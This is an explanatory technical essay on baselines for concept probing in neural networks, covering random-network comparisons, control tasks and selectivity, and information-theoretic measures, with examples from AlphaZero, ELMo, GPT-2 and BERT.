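# Random-network and control-task baselines for expert concepts decoded from neural networks

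## What a concept probe measures and why an untrained network can pass

Concept probing tests whether a neural network's internal activations carry information about *expert concepts*, properties that specialists in a field have named and defined. Examples include passed pawns in chess, zinc fingers (small protein folds that hold a zinc ion) in biochemistry and halogen groups in chemistry. Researchers usually test for a whole *domain vocabulary*, a fixed list of expert concepts with labels for many inputs, rather than a single concept. The network being tested may have learned to play chess, fill in protein sequences or classify photographs. Domain vocabularies include the terms in the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish, the annotations in the protein database Swiss-Prot and the labels in the image collection Broden.

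A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's *activations*. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Each position produces 16,384 activations per layer in that network, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they relate to a concept such as passed pawns.

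A *linear probe* tests for a connection between a network's activations and a concept. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the tool and compared it to a thermometer that can be inserted at any depth. The researcher runs many labelled inputs through the network, records the activations z at one layer, and fits a weighted sum w·z + b to predict the label, without changing the network. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The concept's *decodability* at that layer is the probe's accuracy on inputs outside its training set.

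The probe is limited to a weighted sum because a more flexible one may compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialized network to whatever causal model one hoped to find in it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second model trained on a network's activations without expert labels. It learns to approximate each set of activations as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the coefficients fᵢ are zero for any one input. Each direction is called a *feature*. After training, researchers compare the inputs on which a feature is active with the inputs that have some concept, and compute a *feature-concept match*. One such score is F1,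 which combines precision (the share of inputs activating the feature that have the concept) with recall (the share of inputs with the concept that activate the feature). Another is intersection over union, the number of inputs with both feature and concept divided by the number with either. A matched feature has to recover the concept by itself, whereas a probe can combine thousands of activations.

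### Three claims

Suppose a probe predicts passed pawns with high accuracy. Someone who reports this may go on to assert any of the following:

1. A probe can decode the concept from the activations.
2. Training made the concept decodable.
3. The network uses the concept to compute its output.

The score supports the first claim but does not settle the other two. On the third, Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers fit the probe after the network has finished training, so the network's own task plays no part in the probe's success. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy that trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

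Evidence for the third claim requires intervening on the network. In *amnesic probing*, which Barez and colleagues review, researchers remove the activations' component along the probe's direction, replacing z with z − (z·w/‖w‖²)w, and check whether the network's behaviour gets worse. A null result is ambiguous because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, divides the first claim into weak and strong decodability. Decodability is weak if the probe works on new inputs similar to those used to fit it, and strong if it still works without refitting after the researcher alters the parts of the input on which the concept depends. Steerability, the counterpart of the third claim, requires that editing the activations changes what the robot does.

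The third claim can be true even if the second is false, because a network can use a concept that training did nothing to make decodable. For example, a probe can calculate material by adding up one side's pieces from the raw board before AlphaZero has trained at all, yet McGrath and colleagues found that material was the main predictor of AlphaZero's evaluation of a position early in training. So when an untrained network does as well as a trained one, that counts against the second claim but has little bearing on the third.

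### Concepts that the input already gives away

A probe can succeed on an untrained network if the concept is a weighted sum of the network's inputs. AlphaZero receives the board as a stack of 8×8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and 0 elsewhere. The number of pawns that the side to move has left is the sum of the 64 entries in one grid. The usual material count, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, is a weighted sum of five grids. A linear probe can find those weights directly from the input. It can also find equivalent weights in the activations of a trained or untrained network, as long as the layers carry the piece positions forward.

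In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) fitted a classifier to counts of short strings in the same conversations, without using a language model, and got 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-play designed to reveal the attribute. As Garg says, such accuracies don't show whether the chatbot represents its users.

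### Concepts that random layers make linear

A chess endgame in which each side has one bishop illustrates the other, less intuitive route. The players have "opposite-coloured bishops" if one bishop stands on a light square and the other on a dark one. Let a be 1 if White's bishop stands on a light square and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for Black's. The concept is then a XOR b, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are equal.

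No linear function pa + qb + r can express this. Its values in the two cases where the concept holds, (1,0) and (0,1), sum to p + q + 2r, and so do its values in the two cases where the concept fails, (0,0) and (1,1). The function therefore cannot be above a threshold in both cases where the concept holds and below it in both cases where it fails. A linear threshold can get at most three of the four cases right, and the least-squares fit is 0.5 everywhere. Using the full board does not help, because the same argument rules out any function that just adds up a contribution from each bishop's square.

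Now add one unit with weights that nobody trained:

h = max(0, 0.8a + 0.6b − 0.7)

A linear probe given a, b and h can compute 1.333a + b − 3.333h, which equals the concept's value in every case.

| White's bishop | Black's bishop | a | b | h | 1.333a + b − 3.333h | Opposite-coloured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark | dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| light | dark | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | yes |
| dark | light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
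| light | light | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | no |

The values 0.8, 0.6 and −0.7 are only an example. Any unit max(0, pa + qb + r) with nonzero p and q will do, provided that the sum inside the brackets is positive in some of the four cases and negative in others. The kink in the ReLU then falls between the cases and makes the two totals unequal. The coefficient that the probe must put on h varies from unit to unit. It equals −2 divided by h(0,0) + h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1), so here it is −2/0.6. If the divisor is close to zero, the coefficient must be huge, and noise or a penalty on large weights can keep the probe from learning it. But a layer has thousands of units, and some of them will have a divisor far enough from zero for the probe to use.

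Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, proved that a single layer of random units, if wide enough, will with high probability make two sets of points linearly separable. They give two bounds on the width, one that grows exponentially with the input dimension and one that does not depend on it. One step of the proof in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) uses the fact that, among many random ReLU units, some output zero for every member of one class. A probe that sums only those units gets zero for that class, so any input with a positive sum belongs to the other.

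These theorems are about separating given points, and they do not guarantee that a probe fitted to a few thousand examples will find a boundary that holds on new ones. A wide enough random layer will also separate meaningless labels. Experiments show, however, that random layers do help on held-out data. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained convolutional network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Test error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent on random features alone, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU.

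Something similar may happen in trained language models. The Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes experiments in which linear probes decoded XORs of unrelated features, including combinations with no apparent use. One commenter suggested that the network represents feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, and that in a space with thousands of dimensions a small systematic difference is enough for a probe. Another suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations because any of them might be useful to later layers. The discussion did not settle which explanation is right. If the first is, a probe would find an expert concept that is an XOR of simpler ones, such as opposite-coloured bishops, even though training had not targeted it.

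### Easier than what?

No layer can add information about the input, so it can seem odd that extra layers help at all. By the *data processing inequality*, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The raw board fully determines whether the bishops are opposite-coloured, and a layer can at best preserve that information.

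Alain and Bengio illustrate how information can be present but hard to extract by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of image data in hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion in time to escape. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an encrypted document. The document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because mutual information is defined without a limit on computation, including the computation needed to break the code.

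What varies from layer to layer is the work left over for whoever wants the answer. Hewitt and colleagues express this with *V-information*, a notion due to Xu and colleagues. Fix a family V of permitted readers, say all linear probes. The uncertainty about a concept Y given a representation R is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach:

H_V(Y|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[R](Y)]

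The V-information, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R), is how much R reduces uncertainty about Y. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information, which is the same for every layer that loses no information. If V contains only linear probes and the four bishop cases are equally common, a and b together carry zero bits of V-information about the concept. Adding the untrained h raises this to one bit.

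The claim that a network makes a concept easier to decode is therefore incomplete without a baseline for comparison. For example, a single random unit made the bishops easier to decode than the board did.

### The baselines

Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers answer this with four main comparisons, each of which excludes a different explanation of the score.

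- Chance, or the majority class. If 90 percent of positions have no passed pawn, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90 percent of the time. A better score excludes lopsided labels as the whole explanation, and that is all it excludes.
- The raw input. Here the researcher trains the same probe, or a similarly simple model, on the input instead of the activations. A network that beats this *input baseline* has made the concept more accessible than it was at the start, though perhaps only by random expansion.
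- A random network. This is a network of the same architecture with freshly initialized or shuffled weights. If the trained network beats it, then the architecture and the expansion do not account for the whole score. Each random draw gives a different network, so a fair comparison takes several of them and a statistical test.
- Random labels. The network stays as it is and the labels change. With shuffled labels that have no structure, the held-out score should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the experiment. A *control task* instead gives each kind of input a random label and sticks to it, so that a probe can succeed by memorizing. The real accuracy minus the control accuracy is the probe's *selectivity*.

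Some of these comparisons are much harder to beat than others. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video-language models, distinguishes controls that score at chance by construction, which only check that the experiment is set up correctly, from baselines that can carry real signal. One such baseline, a probe on the luminance, contrast and motion of the pixels, scored between 0.58 and 0.66, where chance is 0.5. A model that scored 0.65 would have looked well above chance but shown almost nothing beyond what those pixel statistics provide. The weakest model in that comparison beat its baseline by 0.16. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports both kinds of control for the same probes on five language models. The probes consistently beat the shuffled-label control, which stayed near chance, but they beat a classifier given only the words of the scenario across most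 layers in just three of the five models.

Only the random-network baseline directly tests whether training made a concept decodable. The raw input is an incomplete substitute because, as McGrath and colleagues note, even an untrained network gives the probe more numbers than the input does. Their AlphaZero has 16,384 activations per layer, compared with 7,616 input numbers per position. But random layers can also discard information, so an untrained network may score below the raw input, making the raw input the harder baseline to beat. It is safest to run both baselines and compare the trained network with whichever scores higher.

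For images, there is evidence that the two baselines capture different things. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looked for dimensions that recur across 162 trained vision models and compared them with the main components of the raw pixels and with untrained versions of all 79 architectures. The untrained networks shared some structure because they all process the same image statistics, but this structure differed strongly from what the trained models had in common.

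Training starts from an untrained network, so a concept's probe score can be tracked from that baseline. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, fitted probes for 12 linguistic properties at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia language models, starting from the first training step. They also measured how sensitive the training loss was to changes along each probe's directions. Probe scores mostly rose throughout training, while this sensitivity often peaked and then fell. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in the probe score for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. A rising probe score therefore shows that training has changed how well a concept can be decoded, but it is a poor guide to when training was shaping the concept.

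### Gain over baseline

There are two common ways to subtract a baseline. One is the plain difference:

gain = trained − baseline

The other divides that difference by the error that the baseline left:

share of remaining error = (trained − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In an invented example, a probe for passed pawns reaches 0.92 on a trained network and 0.80 on an untrained copy. The gain is 0.12, so training has removed 0.12/0.20, or 60 percent, of the untrained copy's error. A probe for pinned knights reaches 0.62 on the trained network and 0.50 on the untrained copy. The gain is again 0.12, but training has removed only 0.12/0.50, or 24 percent, of the error.

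The share has the advantage of staying the same when accuracy is rescaled. Some papers, including McGrath and colleagues', rescale accuracy on balanced yes-or-no concepts so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. This doubles every difference but doesn't change any share. The drawback is that the share becomes less reliable when the baseline is nearly perfect. With a baseline of 0.98, a change of half a percentage point in the trained network's score moves the share by 25 points, which may be just noise.

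The result of either formula depends heavily on the baseline. In Alain and Bengio's MNIST network, the random layers removed 75 percent of the error left by the raw pixels. If training then reduced the error from 2 percent to 1 percent, the trained network would have removed 87.5 percent of the raw-pixel error but only 50 percent of the untrained network's error.

Garg generalizes the share to (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor), which allows for a ceiling below 1. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. For a concept that the input fully determines, like most chess concepts, the ceiling is 1 and the two formulas agree. Labels from noisy measurements have a lower ceiling. Garg applied the method to scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, to test whether it encodes how much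 genes vary between cells beyond what sequencing depth predicts. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the shares were 57 and 52 percent, much closer together than the raw scores.

The share can also be negative, when a probe scores below the floor. Othello-GPT is a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour during play. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that it represents the board. Garg's floor for this case uses who placed each disc and ignores all later colour changes. It gets 0.80 of the squares right, while a linear probe for black, white or empty gets 0.74, a share of −30 percent. When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which Garg puts at 92 percent of the available room. The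 network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the researcher defines the concept.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that a gain can also be small or negative because a layer contains exactly the part of a concept that the baseline lacks and has dropped the rest. In the bishop example, h alone predicts the concept with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.26, a and b together have an R² of 0, and all three have an R² of 1. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose *conditional probing*, which trains one probe on the baseline and the activations together and another on the baseline alone, then subtracts the second score from the first. They tested it on ELMo, a language model with two layers above its word embeddings, using the embeddings as the baseline. With plain subtraction, information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the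 second. With conditional probing, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word embeddings already supplied.

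## Random labels: control tasks and selectivity in part-of-speech probing

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can score well by learning the concept from its own training labels, while the network supplies little more than a way to tell one input from another. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring how well a probe can score this way by training the same kind of probe a second time, without changing the network, on labels with no linguistic content. The main test case is part-of-speech tagging. Its domain vocabulary is a list of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb, which annotators assigned to the words of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences.

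### One random tag per word

A *word type* is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "dog", and a *token* is one occurrence of that word in a sentence. For each word type v, the researcher draws one tag C(v) at random, with the frequencies of the real tags as probabilities, and then relabels the whole corpus:

f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

If the random draw gives "dog" the adverb tag, "dog" is tagged as an adverb in every training and test sentence. The control tag of "run" also stays the same, even though its real tag depends on the sentence. The researcher trains two probes of identical design on the same activations, one to predict the real tags and the other to predict the control tags. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's.

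The control tags are random, so grammar doesn't help a probe predict them. A probe can do better than chance only if it identifies the word from the activations and has memorized that word's tag. Its best possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang call the two ingredients of a control task structure (the same word always has the same label) and randomness. Without randomness, the labels could follow grammar again, as they would if every word kept its most common real tag. Without structure, each token would get a fresh random label, and nothing the probe memorized from the training set would help on the test set. Held-out accuracy would then be at chance however many words the probe could memorize, so such a *random-target control* cannot measure memorization.

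Many later studies cite control tasks but drop the structure. Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as random labels for inputs. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border and permuted the answers as a control. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 on all six models, so the selectivity of 0.30 to 0.37 is essentially accuracy minus one half. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels, and its control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on a parity task. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) fixed one random answer letter for each of 191 questions about images. Each question is its own type, so a letter memorized in training doesn't help on the test questions, although the fixed letters make this look more like a control task. McGrath and colleagues' random regression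 targets for AlphaZero and the shuffled labels in a study of a molecule generator are also random-target controls.

### Tagging with ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed both layers of ELMo and an untrained encoder. The encoder takes ELMo's trained word embeddings as input, but the recurrent network that combines words with their context has random weights. They used two probes, a linear one and a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. The table gives accuracies in percent. Some of the control accuracies are calculated from the other two columns.

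| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained encoder | multilayer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | multilayer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | multilayer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the multilayer probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorizing. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe of that size could reach most of that accuracy by memorizing each word's usual tag.

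ELMo's trained layers also gain little accuracy over the untrained encoder. With linear probes, the first layer gains 0.9 points, which removes 24 percent of the untrained encoder's error, and the second layer gains 0.3 points, which removes 8 percent. With multilayer probes, the second layer scores slightly below the untrained encoder.

Training matters more for dependency edges, where the probe must find the word on which each word grammatically depends. (In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked".) A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scores 79.9 percent on the untrained encoder, 89.7 on ELMo's first layer and 84.5 on its second. The two trained layers thus eliminate 49 and 23 percent of the errors made with the untrained encoder. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence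 or to the last. Selectivity on the untrained encoder is −4.3, meaning that the probe is 4.3 points less accurate on real dependencies than on the random rules.

### A ranking that reverses

Earlier studies had found ELMo's first layer better than the second for part-of-speech tagging, and the linear probe is also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% versus 96.6%). But selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings, and that probes on that layer use word identity to predict the tag. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy would then reflect easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

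The suggestion is plausible, but these results do not prove it. From the first layer to the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on control tags. The second layer has higher selectivity only because probes on it do much worse at the control task. The reversal does show that the two layers differ in how readily a probe can recover the word, a difference that was not visible in the accuracy on real tags.

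The comparison with the untrained encoder is more persuasive. The probe on ELMo's second layer is slightly more accurate on real tags, 96.6% to 96.3%, but 10.5 points less accurate on the control task. A probe that gets as many tags right with so much less access to word identity must be using something else, presumably something ELMo learned. From accuracy on real tags alone, one might have concluded that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

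### Making a probe selective

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting probes on ELMo's first layer to reduce memorization. A narrow bottleneck worked best for tagging. Cutting the multilayer probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its tagging accuracy by 0.1 points. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, so that its outputs depend on only ten combinations of the activations, raised selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The bottleneck barely affects accuracy on real tags because thousands of nouns can share one direction, but it hinders learning random tags, which the probe must memorize word by word.

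Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity in tagging, though it hurt accuracy on dependency edges. A penalty on large weights helped at the right strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to regularize probes, did not help the multilayer probes at tagging. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging. Both methods are meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but memorizing words doesn't create that gap, because a memorized word list works equally well on new sentences with the same words.

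### What selectivity leaves open

Selectivity compares the accuracy of the same kind of probe on real labels and random ones, using the same activations. Low selectivity means the probe could have matched its real score, or nearly, by memorizing a label for each word type, though it does not show that the probe did so. High selectivity means the probe could not have memorized labels on that scale, so the real labels must line up with the activations in some more regular way.

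The regularity need not come from training. The linear probe has a selectivity of 20.6 even on the untrained encoder, whose random layers have learned nothing about grammar. Similarly, a linear probe can count the pawns in a chess position from an untrained network. If the control task gave each of several hundred openings a random pawn count, the probe would have to recognize every opening and store a number for it. It would probably do badly, so selectivity would be high without any contribution from training.

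A control task can still overturn a result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether a flexible probe could decode answers to an object-colour task from the activations of six language models. On the base version of Llama, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4 percent of the time, which would have counted as a success without the control. But the control probe scored 88.2 percent, and on all six models it matched or beat the real probe. There are only about eight colours, so a probe can score well just by learning which answers are common.

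### Whose accuracy is the control accuracy?

Hewitt and Liang say that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that does not fit. Their probe puts a prefix of 200 trainable vectors before the text and has GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce the tag as its next token, with no classifier on top of the network. This method scored 13.14 percent on a GPT-2 with random weights, barely above the 12.58 percent from always giving the most common tag. A multilayer probe on the same random network scored 47.89 percent. The prompting probe therefore seemed to learn very little by itself.

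It nevertheless scored 74.48 percent on the control task with the trained GPT-2, compared with 69.58 for the multilayer probe and 48.75 for a linear one. It had the lowest selectivity of the three. When Li and colleagues ran the control task on the random GPT-2, its score fell to 7.66 percent, the multilayer probe's to 45.71 and the linear probe's to 35.76. They argue that control accuracy should not depend on the network if it is a property of the probe alone. A network that preserves word identity in a form the probe can easily use makes memorizing the labels easier.

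They are right about the slogan. The ELMo results already show that control accuracy varies with the activations, and the explanation of the reversed ranking depends on that variation. But the measure is still useful, because comparing two probes on the same activations shows which one memorizes more. The prompting probe is also an unusual test case, because its prefix works through all of GPT-2's layers. Those layers are in effect part of the probe, so randomizing them breaks the probe along with the representation. The probe's failure on a random GPT-2 therefore does not show that it memorizes little on a trained one.

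All three probes had positive selectivity on the random GPT-2, between 2.18 and 5.48 points. This is probably an artefact of label frequencies. The most common real tag covers 12.58 percent of cases and the most common control tag 6.58 percent, so a probe that always guessed the most common tag would have a selectivity of 6 points.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question that control tasks were meant to answer. On their view, what activations R encode about a property T is the mutual information I(T;R). Any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

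I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average log loss. The bound is loose by exactly the amount that the probe's predictions differ from the true probabilities. A better probe always gives a tighter bound, so choosing a weaker one for its selectivity makes the estimate worse. In these terms, there is no difference between a probe that extracts the property and one that learns the task.

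They also object to the control task. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves it as well as possible, and they see no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing words, since that is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues change the activations instead of the labels. A *control function* c replaces each word's activations R with something simpler, such as a fixed embedding that ignores the sentence. The gain is I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)), the extra information that the original activations give about the labels T. They tested the multilingual version of the language model BERT in eleven languages, with fastText word embeddings as the control. BERT did better than fastText on part-of-speech tags in only five. In English, the tags carry 3.61 bits of uncertainty, of which fastText leaves 0.39 and BERT 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues divide the difference by the original 3.61 bits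 and report a gain of 4.4 percent. As a share of what fastText leaves, the gain is 41 percent. For English dependency labels, the two figures are 12 and 55 percent. BERT removes about half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves, but this is a small share of the total because fastText already removes most of it.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original question in the same terms. Rearranging the formula shows that a probe's loss equals H(T) − I(T;R) plus the probe's own error, so a low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. They also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent up to irrelevant terms. This argument is less convincing, because the derivation treats control labels as independent of the activations, but a control tag is a function of the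 word, which the activations reveal. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and log loss agreed no better with each other.

The more serious problem for the objection is that it implies a perfect probe would reveal something about language but not about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences do. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction, which they say nobody has yet tried to do, except possibly Xu and colleagues, who introduced V-information.

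### Counting the probe's effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps the flexible probe but measures how many bits are needed to send the labels with its help. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, she sends a small first block uncompressed, using log₂K bits per label for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂p bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process. If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits. Random tags for each word take more bits because later blocks keep introducing words whose tags the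 probe hasn't learned. A second method, the *variational code*, directly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights.

The difference is clearest on ELMo's word embeddings, where a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7 percent on real tags and 96.3 percent on control tags. This negative selectivity would suggest that the embeddings represent the random tags better than the real ones. But the online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the control tags. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and description length in none. The variational method also prunes units that the probe does not need, leaving 33 and 49 inputs to the probe's last two layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the control tags.

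Encoding the real tags takes 96 kilobits with ELMo's first layer and 115 with its second, so the first layer is the better source of parts of speech by description length as well as by accuracy. This suggests that the second layer's higher selectivity mostly reflects a difference in how the two layers encode word identity.

Description length, unlike selectivity, can be compared directly between a trained and an untrained network. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random matrices and measured the online code length again on a larger set of tasks.

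| Task | Word embeddings | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Share of the saving from random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 kbit | 294 kbit | 192 kbit | 62% |
| Constituents (type of phrase) | 1149 kbit | 1081 kbit | 570 kbit | 12% |

Most of the saving over word embeddings requires no training of those layers for parts of speech, whereas nearly all of it requires training for constituents. The upper layers' training therefore matters comparatively little for part-of-speech tagging, the usual test case for probing methods. As an exception, in coreference, where the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter on the random second layer (54.3 kilobits) than on the trained one (56.8 kilobits).

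### What plays the part of a word?

A researcher who sets up a control task in chess, biology or chemistry has to choose what counts as a type, and the type has to recur or the probe has nothing to memorize. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech tags in six languages. They could not do the same for news topics, because a topic label belongs to a whole article, so they compared the news-topic probes with an untrained network instead. Full chess positions and whole molecules pose the same problem, since most occur only once in a dataset. The type must be something coarser, such as the opening from which a position arose or a molecule's *scaffold*, the core ring structure it shares with related compounds. If the researcher then assigns each scaffold entirely to the training set or the test set, as a strict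 test of generalization would require, the two sets share no types and control accuracy drops to chance.

Types can also be too coarse. Proteins are chains of amino acids, or residues, of 20 kinds, and a probe can easily memorize 20 random labels. Almost any probe would have near-ceiling control accuracy, so selectivity would be low whatever the network had learned. Wang and colleagues, who measure decodability by selectivity, match the type to the concept, using word pairs for statistics about pairs and word triples for statistics about triples. In proteins, triples of residues would give 8,000 types. For labels on whole proteins, the natural type is a family of related sequences. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) notes that similar sequences stay close together even in a transformer with random weights, and uses such a network to estimate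 how much of a probe's score comes from sequence similarity alone.

For some concepts, the type of the word or residue already determines the label. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed language models for the number of times a given letter occurs in a word, and argues that word-type controls do not suit this task because each word has one fixed count. Similarly, a table of the 20 amino acids is enough to tell whether a residue is hydrophobic (water-repelling). For such concepts, memorizing each type's label is a legitimate way to know them, and the useful comparison is with the raw input. Residue type does not, however, determine whether a residue is in a zinc finger. Cysteine and histidine typically hold the zinc, so type is a helpful clue, but most cysteines are not in zinc fingers.

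Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, offer a good model for making the choice. They let two language models reason in writing on 25 tasks and recorded the activations at each token. They then inserted each of these into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it "recovering" if the answer came out right. Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The likely shortcut here is position, because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often. They therefore used position as the type, in two ways:

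- The *origin control* gives all activations at one position the same random label. This is the construction of Hewitt and Liang with positions in place of words. Control probes scored 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen.
- The *within-position control* keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, while which question succeeds becomes random. Control probes scored 0.552 and 0.532.

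The origin control measures how well a probe could predict labels that depended only on position. The within-position control measures how much position helps in predicting the actual labels, which is usually the more relevant question. LLaMA's probes score 0.336 above chance, and position can account for 0.052 of that, or 15 percent. For Qwen, the share is 11 percent. The method also identifies a failure on one task, Causal Judgement, where Qwen's probe scored 0.524, only 0.042 above its within-position control.

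The second control would be easy to apply to expert concepts. A chess researcher could shuffle the passed-pawn labels among positions from the same opening, and a biochemist could shuffle zinc-finger labels among residues of the same type. A probe could then beat chance only by recognizing the opening or residue type and using how often the label occurs in it. Each opening or residue type needs many examples, because an opening that occurs only once in the data keeps its real label after the shuffle. Many such openings would raise the control score and make the probe look worse than it is.

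## Random weights: comparing BERT and Pythia with untrained copies

Control tasks keep the network and randomize the labels. To test whether training made a concept decodable, a researcher has to keep the labels, randomize the network's weights, and compare the results with those from the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test and applies it to the language models BERT and Pythia.

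The title alludes to an experiment in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found active spots in its brain cavity and spine. The spots were false positives from testing thousands of locations at once, and none remained once they corrected for the number of tests.

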